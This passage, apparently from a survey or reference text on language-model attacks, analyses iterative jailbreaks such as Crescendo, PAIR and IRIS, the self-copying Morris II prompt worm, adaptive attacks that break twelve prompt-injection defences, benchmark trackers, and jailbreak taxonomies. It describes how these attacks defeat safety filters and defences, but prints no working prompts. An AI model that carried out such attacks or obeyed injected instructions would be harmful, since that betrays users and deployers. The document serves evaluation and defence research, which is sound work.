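| Attack | What returns | Who reads it | Who chooses the next input | Where the loop runs | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takemoto's method | Latest rewording; verdict on the answer | Target (rewording); judge (answer) | Target | Across independent calls | Success or 25 rewrites |
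| IRIS | Reply and explanation of the refusal | Length rule; target | Target, in the attacker's role | Between calls to one model in two roles | Long reply, then one final call; or four failed rounds |
| Crescendo by hand | Replies | Person; target | Person | Inside one conversation | Success or four attempts |
| Crescendomation | Replies, summaries and scores | Attacker model; judges; target | Attacker model | Inside one conversation | Success or ten rounds per run |
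| J2 | Failed conversations and verdicts | Attacker model; judge | Attacker model | Inside and across conversations | Success or no strategies left |

### Four meanings of "simple"

Takemoto describes the rewriting method as "extremely simple", Ramesh and colleagues call IRIS "simple", and Russinovich and colleagues call Crescendo "a simple multi-turn jailbreak". The word could mean that an attack needs few queries, no second model, only ordinary language, or no expertise.

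The claim that these attacks need few queries has the most evidence, although each paper counts something different. Takemoto averages the iterations in successful runs, while Russinovich and his colleagues report the length of the shortest successful attack. The IRIS figure includes calls to the model as both attacker and target, so it comes closest to what an attacker would pay for.

Whether an attack needs a second model depends largely on how the researchers set it up. Takemoto's procedure uses GPT-3.5 for the first rephrasing and for judging, whatever the target. Crescendo needs no other model when a person runs it, while Crescendomation needs an attacker and three judges. When the target was GPT-4, GPT-4 also served as the attacker and all three judges. Takemoto ran PAIR with one model as both attacker and target, and on GPT-4 it reached an ASR of 84.6%, close to the 85.4% of Takemoto's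 supposedly simpler method. Using a single model therefore does not distinguish these attacks from PAIR. The experiments do show that prompts work best on the model that wrote them. Ramesh and colleagues also found this when they exchanged refined prompts between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo and the ASR fell in both directions.

Takemoto used length to measure how ordinary the prompts' language was. Successful prompts for GPT-3.5 were on average 2.5 words longer than the original questions, compared with 20.1 words longer for PAIR. A short prompt isn't necessarily a natural one, but a filter that looks for long, elaborate scenarios would have little to detect. Russinovich and colleagues describe Crescendo's messages as benign and print conversations as evidence, but they did not ask outside readers to rate the messages.

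None of the three papers measured expertise. Takemoto concludes that efficient attacks are possible in "a general user's computing environment", which is a claim about equipment. Russinovich and colleagues write that users can easily exploit methods like theirs, but the people who carried out Crescendo by hand had invented it. They succeeded on the nine requests where the program failed, which, if anything, suggests that experience may still help. Panfilov and colleagues list Crescendo among the automated attacks whose instructions contain examples chosen by people, so the program doesn't remove the need for expertise either. *M2S* (2025), by contrast, describes multi-turn attacks by people as slow, expensive and dependent on experts, as part of its case for converting such conversations into single prompts. It doesn't test beginners either. A direct test would be to give the published description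 to people with no experience and record how many succeed and how long they take.

### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Takemoto's experiments cover models from 2023, and those on IRIS end with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Takemoto also tested the method across three versions of GPT-3.5, from March to November 2023. Its ASR stayed above 80%, while that of handwritten jailbreaks fell from 77.2% to 51.3%. These results cover only eight months of one model family, so they are only weak evidence about current systems. The closest recent comparison is Franco's single persuasive rephrasing, whose ASR stayed below 8% on three Anthropic models from 2026, but that attack used a separate model for the rewriting and did not repeat it.

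In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Crescendo on the same 159 HarmBench requests against several targets. The ASR was 78.6% on GPT-4o, 62.9% on Gemini 3 Pro, 30.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25.2% on GPT-5 and 21.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Crescendo no longer succeeds nearly every time, as it did in 2024, but the decline is uneven, and Gemini 3 Pro remained almost as vulnerable as GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the judge, or the number of turns and retries, could change how the attacks ranked. Their figures are therefore safer to compare with one another than with those from 2024.

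Two other papers use Crescendo as a baseline for their own attacks. In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026), Crescendo succeeded on four of 12 tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and on two of 12 against both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that Crescendo had an ASR of 10.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 with one try per HarmBench request, and 40.9% with ten. CoFiBreak's own attacks were conversations developed on a small Llama model and replayed unchanged. If the Crescendo conversations were also replays, the Opus figures probably understate what a live attacker could do, because many of the questions would refer to replies that Opus never gave.

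*ADVERSA* (2026) tested a different multi-turn attacker, with only five conversations per target. The attacker succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of these four successes came on the first message, and only the one against GPT-5.2 followed a refusal and a change of approach, so the success rates are almost no evidence of how well these models resist gradual steering. The attacker model also refused to write three of the messages meant for Gemini, which made Gemini look somewhat safer than it was.

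Crescendo is still known largely for its early results. Kumari's *Explained*, a November 2026 article in Business Standard, uses it as a standard example and repeats Microsoft's claim that it could bypass safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Researchers also continue to test attacks of this kind on old models. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (October 2026) uses Crescendo as a baseline, and its targets are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, two versions of GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models.

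## Prompt injection: adaptive attacks and self-copying prompts

So far, the attacker has been a user who wants a forbidden answer. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants text where the user's application will read it. Researchers call two prompt injection procedures "iterative". In the first, the attacker tunes an instruction against a defence, learning from each failure, before using it on anyone. In the second, the instruction makes one application copy the instruction into its output, which a second application then reads.

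MITRE, a US non-profit, lists adaptive attacks and self-copying prompts separately in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In *LLM Prompt Crafting*, an attacker "may iterate on the prompt" until it works consistently. *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* covers an injection that causes a model to reproduce the prompt in its output, so that it can spread to other models and persist on the system. The second definition does not require anyone to revise the prompt.

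### An instruction that copies itself

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the standard example. They called it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, and Morris II does this with text that a language model reads. If G is the model and x is the prompt, the simpler of their two definitions is

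G(x) → x

The output is identical to the input. In the second form, the prompt sits inside a longer text, with w before it and y after it, and the model produces a harmful payload together with the prompt:

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

The sign ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end.

A prompt that copies itself into a model's output spreads only if the application passes that output on. Cohen and colleagues tested two kinds of email assistant that do this. The first stores incoming mail and looks up relevant old messages when it drafts a reply (retrieval-augmented generation). An infected message does nothing until the assistant retrieves it, and then the reply carries a copy to the next assistant. The second kind uses the model's output to decide what to do with a message, so an infected message can trigger its own forwarding at once. Neither attack requires the recipient to click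 on anything, but as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the application must still store, retrieve and process the text automatically.

Morris II therefore feeds outputs back without learning from them. PAIR uses an attacker model to write a new prompt after a refusal, but Morris II has no attacker model or judge. Each new assistant's model sees different surrounding text, because every mailbox holds different messages, but the instruction stays the same. If a model fails to copy it, that branch of the chain ends. With imperfect copying, versions that spread better could in principle become more common, as in a genetic algorithm. The formal definition excludes imperfect copying, since it requires x to come out unchanged.

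The revised study, from January 2025, used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed US energy company. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant in one configuration. An ordinary ASR would be hard to interpret here because the danger depends on how many messages each infected assistant sends. At one in five, the worm grows only if each infected assistant sends more than five messages on average, assuming all the recipients have equally vulnerable assistants that are not already infected.

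The evidence for such worms comes from demonstrations. Cohen and colleagues ran the first version of their study in virtual machines on their own laptops, using an email application they had written and their own correspondence. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) counts three AI worms among the 36 prompt-injection incidents it surveys. One of the three worms is a demonstration that spreads between coding assistants through shared code repositories. The 2026 threat analysis treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence of one spreading on public email systems.

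An injection can also stop at different stages as it spreads, and a single success rate does not show which. In 2026, Wang and Zhang followed a harmless marker through systems of several cooperating models and recorded whether each model was exposed to it, stored it, relayed it and acted on it. Across 950 runs with five models, every model was fully exposed, and the models differed only at the later stages.

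An attack can also both copy itself and adapt. Morris II only copies itself, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that also uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine it reaches. The worm was tested inside a contained virtual network.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence on the other loop, in which an attacker tunes an instruction against a defence, comes from Nasr and colleagues. Ten of their 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injections and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) to stop jailbreaks. The defences work in four ways:

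- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markings or instructions to the model's input.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that screen text separately from the main model.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

For each defence, the researchers chose from four families of attack whichever they expected to work best. They used gradients only against RPO, because they consider gradient methods unreliable on text. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model made five attempts per session and received the output and a score after each. The researchers also used the scores to update the model's parameters. This attack ran for 32 sessions per test case. In the search attack, one language model rewrote promising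 earlier attempts, using written feedback and a score from 1 to 10 from another model. This attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family was the human contest.

Nasr and colleagues tested the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain an injection. They compared the search with the benchmark's own static attack, a standard template. The table gives attack success rates for two models, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

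| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
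| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defenses did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 96% with the search, compared with a reported 2% with AgentDojo's static attacks. Two attacks on RPO succeeded 96% and 98% of the time, and the success rate against Circuit Breakers was 100%. StruQ failed in every case tested. In the Data Sentinel test, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the one assigned, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The researchers checked all the successes by hand because an attack program can learn to exploit its own scoring rule.

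The rise in attack success rates from near zero to above 90% partly reflects which model each defence was tested on. Nasr and colleagues mention success rates "as low as 1%" for static attacks on the first two prompting defences. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a static test would have shown that Spotlighting added little on that model.

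Some of the defences helped. Spotlighting, a prompting defence, lowered the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although the paper concludes that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. With 80 test cases, the choice of cases alone can't explain a gap that large, but the search's results also vary considerably from run to run. PIGuard reduced the success rate on all four models tested, but on Gemini it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed, which few companies would accept.

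The study left out defences that make the assistant settle on a plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the selected scenarios, an injection cannot succeed against such an assistant because the injected text cannot influence which actions it takes. These designs suit fewer tasks, since an assistant often needs to read something before it knows what to do. The results are strong evidence against the 12 defences tested, but much weaker evidence about whether restricting what an assistant can do works.

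### The human contest

For the contest, Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes and set 40 challenges. Participants wrote text to be inserted into the data an assistant would read, then watched the assistant's reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The researchers report that participants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

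Those counts show that the defences can fail, but the success rates per submission are a poor measure of how much the defences help. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter probably did not make the model easier to attack. The contest rewarded short prompts, so participants had a reason to keep shortening and resubmitting an attack that already worked, and each successful resubmission raised the rate.

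The published rates include 0.0% for GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, which seems to conflict with the claim that participants beat every challenge. Rounding may explain it. Alternatively, the contest rates may count only attacks in which the assistant finished both the user's task and the attacker's, while the paper's main counts include any attack in which it finished the attacker's.

### Why fixed test sets gave low rates

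A static set consists of attacks that worked on an earlier system. Developers can train a defence on those attacks or adjust it until it stops them, and the test then measures how well the defence recognises familiar examples. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

The static attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini both without a defence and with every defence tested, so the test could not have detected any benefit from a defence. The 0% score also made the undefended model look safe, although the search attack succeeded against it in 75% of cases.

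Test results also depend on which systems the attacks were developed against. In an analysis of a later competition, NIST found that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A set of attacks collected from weak or old models can therefore make a new model look stronger than it is. It is less likely to make the model look weaker than it is, because even an old, generic attack reveals a real weakness if it works.

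Static tests can also rank models in the wrong order. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with 3.6% of the single prompts and in 16.2% of the conversations, while the success rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco's "prompt injection" appears to include what this reference calls jailbreaks, so the study is only indirect evidence about planted instructions.

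Developers can use adaptive attacks for training as well as testing. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image classifiers, training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since trained an attacker model called GPT-Red through self-play and used its attacks to make GPT-5.6 substantially harder to inject. Such training can still leave a model exposed to kinds of attack that the attacker never tried.

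### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a US company that tests and secures AI systems, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often a prompt injection succeeds against a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which did worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

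Neither report says whether later attacks respond to the failure of earlier ones, but they probably do not. Gray Swan had already helped build a benchmark with the same limit of 15 attempts, together with Anthropic and the British and US government AI institutes. TechFeed describes it as 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. A test that draws its attacks from a ready-made collection is static, however many attempts it allows. The matching limit suggests, but does not prove, that the tracker uses this benchmark or a successor.

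However, such collections originate in adaptive attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants could see how an assistant responded and try again before submitting an attack for judging. An attack counted only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. The researchers selected 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks as a benchmark. Somebody may have spent hours adapting one of these attacks to a model from 2025, but it becomes a static attack when a tester replays it unchanged against a model from 2026.

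This limits what the tracker can show about effort. Participants in the competition needed about 31 attempts for each success, all before the benchmark existed. If the tracker uses attacks of this kind, it measures what an attacker can do with techniques others have already found. The 94.3% rate for Nemotron then means that deploying a known attack against it takes very little effort. The 2.3% rate for Gemini 4 Argon means that known attacks seldom work on it, but doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to find a new one.

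Even for known attacks, the success rate does not show how many attempts are needed. Nemotron's 94.3% could mean that each attempt has about a 17% chance of success in every scenario, or that the first attempt succeeds in 94.3% of scenarios and no attempt succeeds in the rest. Publishing the rate after one attempt would help distinguish these cases. Anthropic did so for the earlier benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Opus 5, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

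The choice of 15 attempts also matters, because a model's score at 15 doesn't show how quickly the attack success rate would rise with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the rate with a hundred would have been about 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

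Gray Swan runs the tracker and says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and it has raised $40 million from investors led by Wing VC and Madrona. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection. That result doesn't suggest favouritism, but Gray Swan also sells software that blocks attacks, and alarming figures help sell it. Publishing the test procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it would be more reassuring than a statement of independence.

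### How much a real attacker can see

Companies that deploy these systems can fairly object that fully adaptive testing assumes an unusually well-equipped attacker. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model received a description of the defence, and some of the scores came from probabilities that a commercial service may not reveal. The search attack used the filters' confidence scores. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page often doesn't know which assistant will read it, what the user will ask or whether the attack worked. Dziemian and colleagues call their setup "more permissive than typical real-world conditions", because contestants saw the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. They treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

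Nasr and colleagues accept much of this, since they did not set out to measure how hard each defence is to break. They also think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But they reject the idea that a defence is secure because breaking it takes a few days of computing.

Their results suggest that some of the extra access matters less than the objection implies. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about the defence and in 95% with full information. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. One person could try that many by hand, though the count excludes failed searches and the program had feedback that an outsider might lack.

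An attacker can often get such feedback without accessing the victim's system, by buying access to the same product and practising on it. This works best against a widely sold assistant that uses the same filter for every customer, and worst against a company's private system, whose tools and data are unfamiliar to the attacker. An attacker can adapt a self-copying prompt only through this kind of practice, because they take no part in the exchange once the prompt starts to spread.

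## How published taxonomies sort the same attacks

Three taxonomies put AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that generates new jailbreaks from old ones, in three different classes: "heuristic-based", "automatic" and "adversarial robustness". None of these labels is wrong, because the taxonomies sort attacks by different properties, though the class names often don't show which. Seven recent taxonomies use four main properties between them: how the prompt is made, why it works, what access the attacker needs and what harm the attacker seeks.

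### What each scheme sorts by

Chu and colleagues, whose study is also known as JailbreakRadar, sort 17 attacks by how the prompt came about. They ask first whether the attack alters the original question, and then what technique produces the altered version. One attack leaves the question alone and changes only the settings with which the model picks its words, so it has a class of its own, called parameter-based. The other 16 attacks fall into five classes:

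- Human-based attacks are jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online.
- Obfuscation-based attacks encode, translate or split up the request.
- Heuristic-based attacks search by random mutation or with a genetic algorithm.
- Feedback-based attacks revise the prompt using gradients or scores.
- Fine-tuning-based attacks train a model to write jailbreaks.

*Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also sorts attacks mainly by how they are carried out. It separates prompt attacks from "optimized" attacks, attacks on applications and theft of the model itself. Prompt attacks include jailbreaks, which are either manual or automatic.

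Three other schemes sort attacks by why the prompt works. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) traces each attack to a gap in the model's training. Under *competing objectives*, the prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. Under *mismatched generalization*, the request comes in a form, such as a rare language or a cipher, that the model learned to read but that its safety training never covered. The paper takes these two ideas from earlier work and adds a third, *adversarial robustness*, where safety training covered the request so thinly that small changes to the text get past it. A fourth class is for attacks that combine two or more of these.

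*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) divides jailbreaks into seven families by how they work on the model: impersonation and fiction, persuasion, claims of special privileges, overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals and data poisoning. Here "data poisoning" means filling the conversation with bad examples, false premises or gradually worse requests, though the term usually refers to corrupting a model's training data.

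*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) presents a taxonomy, version 0.7, that Maple, Tapwal and colleagues drew up for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The taxonomy covers single-message attacks and sorts them by how the message manipulates the model. It groups 17 mechanisms into eight categories and four families, and each attack prompt goes under exactly one mechanism. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, keeps this structure.

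Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), first divide attacks by access, into black-box and white-box, and then sort each group by technique. They treat techniques as components that an attack can combine, so one attack may appear in several places.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy first sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. For generative AI, the goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or get it to do what its owner forbids. Jailbreaks mostly serve the last goal, which NIST calls misuse enablement. NIST then divides jailbreaks by technique into manual methods, optimization and automated red teaming with an attacker model.

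Chu and colleagues sort harm more finely, dividing their test questions into 16 kinds of prohibited content, and they classify attacks separately. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that many filters in use are built on categories of harm alone. These categories help little partway through an attack like Crescendo, because the attacker asks for nothing harmful in the early messages.

### Six attacks in seven schemes

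The table shows where six attacks belong in each scheme. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | Crescendo | Hand-written role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Feedback-based | Feedback-based | Heuristic-based | Heuristic-based | Not covered | Human-based |
| NIST | Optimization | Model-based red teaming | Optimization* | Optimization or model-based red teaming* | Model-based red teaming | Manual, competing objectives |
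| Giarrusso and colleagues | Appendix: feedback-driven optimization | Appendix: refinement by a language model | Appendix: genetic algorithms | Appendix: genetic algorithms | Data poisoning* | Impersonation and fiction |
| Liao and colleagues | Optimized attack* | Automatic jailbreak* | Automatic jailbreak | Automatic jailbreak | Manual or automatic jailbreak* | Manual jailbreak |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Adversarial robustness | Competing objectives | Adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness (as LLM-Fuzzer) | Not covered | Competing objectives |
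| Hong and colleagues | White-box: suffix manipulation and gradient-based optimization | Black-box: written by a language model | Black-box: heuristic algorithms | Black-box: written by a language model | Black-box: gradual escalation | Black-box: concealed intent and behaviour vulnerabilities |
| Maple and colleagues | Finished text only* | Finished text only* | Finished text only* | Finished text only* | Not covered | One mechanism* |

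Only Chu and colleagues' scheme puts PAIR and GCG in the same class. The two attacks have little in common except that each uses feedback from one attempt to guide the next. Three of the seven schemes don't cover Crescendo. MLCommons deliberately excludes it because its taxonomy is limited to single messages, and none of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues chose is a multi-turn conversation.

The MLCommons scheme sorts a prompt by its wording alone ("finished text only"), so a prompt gets the same label whether PAIR found it or a person wrote it in one attempt. This suits a benchmark that will replay fixed prompts, but the label doesn't record anything about the search.

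The schemes also differ on what access an attack requires. Chu and colleagues call AutoDAN a white-box attack, while Hong and colleagues call it black-box. AutoDAN doesn't need gradients, so it fits Hong and colleagues' class of heuristic algorithms, but it needs a score from inside the model. Hong and colleagues also define an intermediate level, gray-box, for an attacker who can see such signals, and AutoDAN would fit better there. Adding to the confusion, two different attacks are called AutoDAN, one using a genetic algorithm and the other using gradients. Peláez-González and colleagues list both.

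The schemes also classify GCG's access differently, depending on whether the label covers finding the attack string or using it. Chu and colleagues call GCG white-box because the search needs gradients. Giarrusso and colleagues call the resulting strings a black-box attack because they can also work on models whose parameters the attacker never sees.

### When "manual" includes a feedback loop

Liao and colleagues define automatic jailbreaks as those that run without human intervention, and write that an additional step of self-optimization sets them apart. They give AutoDAN and GPTFuzz as examples. Both start from jailbreaks that people wrote, so "without human intervention" can only refer to what happens after that.

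But their description of manual jailbreaks includes much the same step. A person writes a template, studies the model's replies, changes strategy and tries again. By this definition, somebody who runs Crescendo by hand is making a manual attack, and so is somebody who pastes an old role-play prompt once and gives up. The first attacker uses a feedback loop and the second doesn't. The survey's own examples are just as mixed. One is DeepInception, a ready-made template of nested stories. Another is Analysis-Based Jailbreak, which Liao and colleagues describe with a formula that can be written as

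S* = argmax_S M(T(S(x)))

Here x is a harmful request, S is a way of rewriting it, T is the target model and M is an evaluator that scores how harmful the reply is. The attacker looks for the rewriting S* that gets the highest score. The formula isn't specific to manual work and describes the aim of GPTFuzz equally well.

The separate class of optimized attacks makes the boundary harder to find. Liao and colleagues define these as attacks that improve step by step until they reach the best result. AutoDAN fits this definition, but they classify it as an automatic jailbreak. They classify QROA, a black-box attack that changes words to increase a reward, as an optimized attack, although it also produces jailbreaks. They add that optimization can be combined with jailbreaks or prompt injection, which suggests that it is a property an attack may have, not a separate kind of attack.

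"Manual" is a reasonable class because its members all involve human labour, which a company needs to consider when estimating how many people could mount an attack. The label causes problems when readers take it to mean that the attacker ignores the target's output. Asking who chooses the next input avoids this misreading, because Crescendo then counts as a loop whether a person or a program runs it.

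### Heuristic-based or feedback-based

The first version of Chu and colleagues' study, from February 2024, sorted 13 attacks into four classes: human-based, obfuscation-based, optimization-based and parameter-based. The current version covers 17 attacks and replaces the optimization-based class with heuristic-based, feedback-based and fine-tuning-based classes. The old class was broad but easy to apply, since it only required that a program improve the prompt. Splitting it created a dispute about what counts as feedback.

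Chu and colleagues define feedback-based methods as those that change prompts "in a targeted manner" using information from earlier attempts, "such as gradient information or jailbreak scores". GCG and PAIR fit this definition. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz also rely on scores, so by this definition they belong with PAIR, but Chu and colleagues class them as heuristic-based.

Feedback guides the next change in PAIR and GCG but only selects among variants in AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. The words "in a targeted manner" could justify the split on that basis, and the difference could explain why one method needs fewer attempts than another. The distinction is less clear for GCG, which also tests a batch of candidates and keeps the best, as a genetic algorithm does. "Directed" and "selected" would be more accurate names than "feedback-based" and "heuristic-based", since both groups use feedback.

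The classes also differ in where the search starts. According to the project's web page, *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, all three heuristic-based methods need an existing jailbreak, and none of the four feedback-based methods does. Chu and colleagues say this is because heuristic methods are more complex and need good starting points to narrow the search, but the running times don't show greater complexity. GPTFuzz, a heuristic-based method, took 338 minutes to work through 160 questions, while GCG, a feedback-based method, took 2,162.

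For a defender, an attack's starting prompt may matter more than its search method. Prompts from AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and LAA (a random search that begins with a template) averaged more than 300 tokens, compared with about 15 for a plain question. MasterKey's prompts were just as long, although it is in the fine-tuning-based class. All four attacks start from a long human-written jailbreak. PAIR and TAP, which have no such seed, produced relatively short prompts. A filter that looks for the typical length or phrasing of old jailbreaks therefore might work against all four seeded attacks, whichever class they are in.

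### Success rates by class

Chu and colleagues tested the 17 attacks on eight models, but the attacks that need access to a model's internals ran only on the five open ones. Averaging their published rates over those five models puts the classes on an equal footing:

| Class | Number of attacks | Average ASR | Range across attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic-based | 3 | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.85 |
| Parameter-based | 1 | 0.68 | – |
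| Feedback-based | 4 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Human-based | 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 to 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning-based | 2 | 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Obfuscation-based | 4 | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.52 |
| Plain question, no attack | – | 0.40 | – |

The heuristic-based class leads largely because of LAA, which averaged 0.85. GPTFuzz, at 0.53, did slightly worse than GCG and TAP, both at 0.57. With three or four attacks in a class, one strong method can change the ranking, so the table is weak evidence that genetic or random search is better in general. The parameter-based attack drew 50 responses to each question and needed only one success, so some of its 0.68 may come from repetition.

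Three of the six classes did no better than asking the question directly, partly because many of the questions were mild. When asked directly, the models answered 86% of questions about political activities and 94% of those about disclosing the use of AI, but only 8% of those about terrorism. Averaged over all 17 attacks and eight models, the ASR for terrorism rose to 34%, while the ASR for political activities fell to 67%. An attack can make a model refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. The clearest example is AIM, a human-based prompt, which succeeded on 99% of questions against Vicuna but on none against Llama 3, which answered 39% when asked directly. Llama 3's developers may have trained it to recognise well-known jailbreaks.

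The ranking also depends on the targets. Translation into Zulu had an ASR of 0.18 on Vicuna and 0.76 on GPT-4. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's ability to read languages and encodings that weaker models can't. The low average for obfuscation is therefore at least partly due to the weakness of the five open models. All eight targets are old, and obfuscation might rank higher or lower on current models, which understand more encodings but have also had more safety training.

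### Automated search in an appendix

Giarrusso and colleagues tested their seven families in a contest. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome tried to make Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, produce biased or dangerous text, reveal a hidden word or break other rules. The researchers labelled all 1,364 conversations by hand, and 185 (13.6%) were successful.

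An appendix by Giarrusso and colleagues sorts automated attacks by how a program generates them: feedback-driven optimization (GCG), genetic algorithms (AutoDAN and GPTFuzz) or refinement by a language model (PAIR and TAP). The feedback group includes GCG but not PAIR, so its boundary differs from the one Chu and colleagues draw. All three definitions mention feedback, so the first group's name doesn't distinguish it from the other two. The genetic algorithms select prompts by a score based on the target's responses, and the attacker models analyse why earlier attempts failed.

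The researchers call this second sorting "orthogonal" to the seven families, meaning that an attack can be classified under both. This works well for PAIR, because most of its successes in the original study came from its role-play instructions, so many of its finished prompts would also belong under impersonation. A filter that detects role-play might catch those prompts without any information about the program that generated them.

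In the contest data, though, a label from one sorting could replace a label from the other. The students had no time to run search programs, but they could paste in strings that other researchers' programs had found. When a conversation relied mainly on such a string, the researchers labelled it "Automatic Attacks" instead of giving it one of the seven families. The label is misleading because these were static attacks, and the search had taken place long before.

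Automatic Attacks had the highest success rate in the contest, 23.5%, compared with 17.2% for data poisoning and 15.1% for impersonation. But the first figure comes from only 12 successes in 51 conversations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The category may also overlap with "lexical techniques", which belongs to the obfuscation family. That label includes trigger phrases that a program has discovered, and it also had 12 successes when used alone.

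The scheme of Peláez-González and colleagues works less well for automated search, because it has to assign each program a reason for its success. They put PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under adversarial robustness. Yet TAP extends PAIR with a wider search, which may find a better prompt, but it is hard to see why it would exploit a different gap in the model's training. They seem to have sorted the two methods by surface features, since they describe PAIR as generating secondary goals for the model and TAP as a more sophisticated form of paraphrasing.

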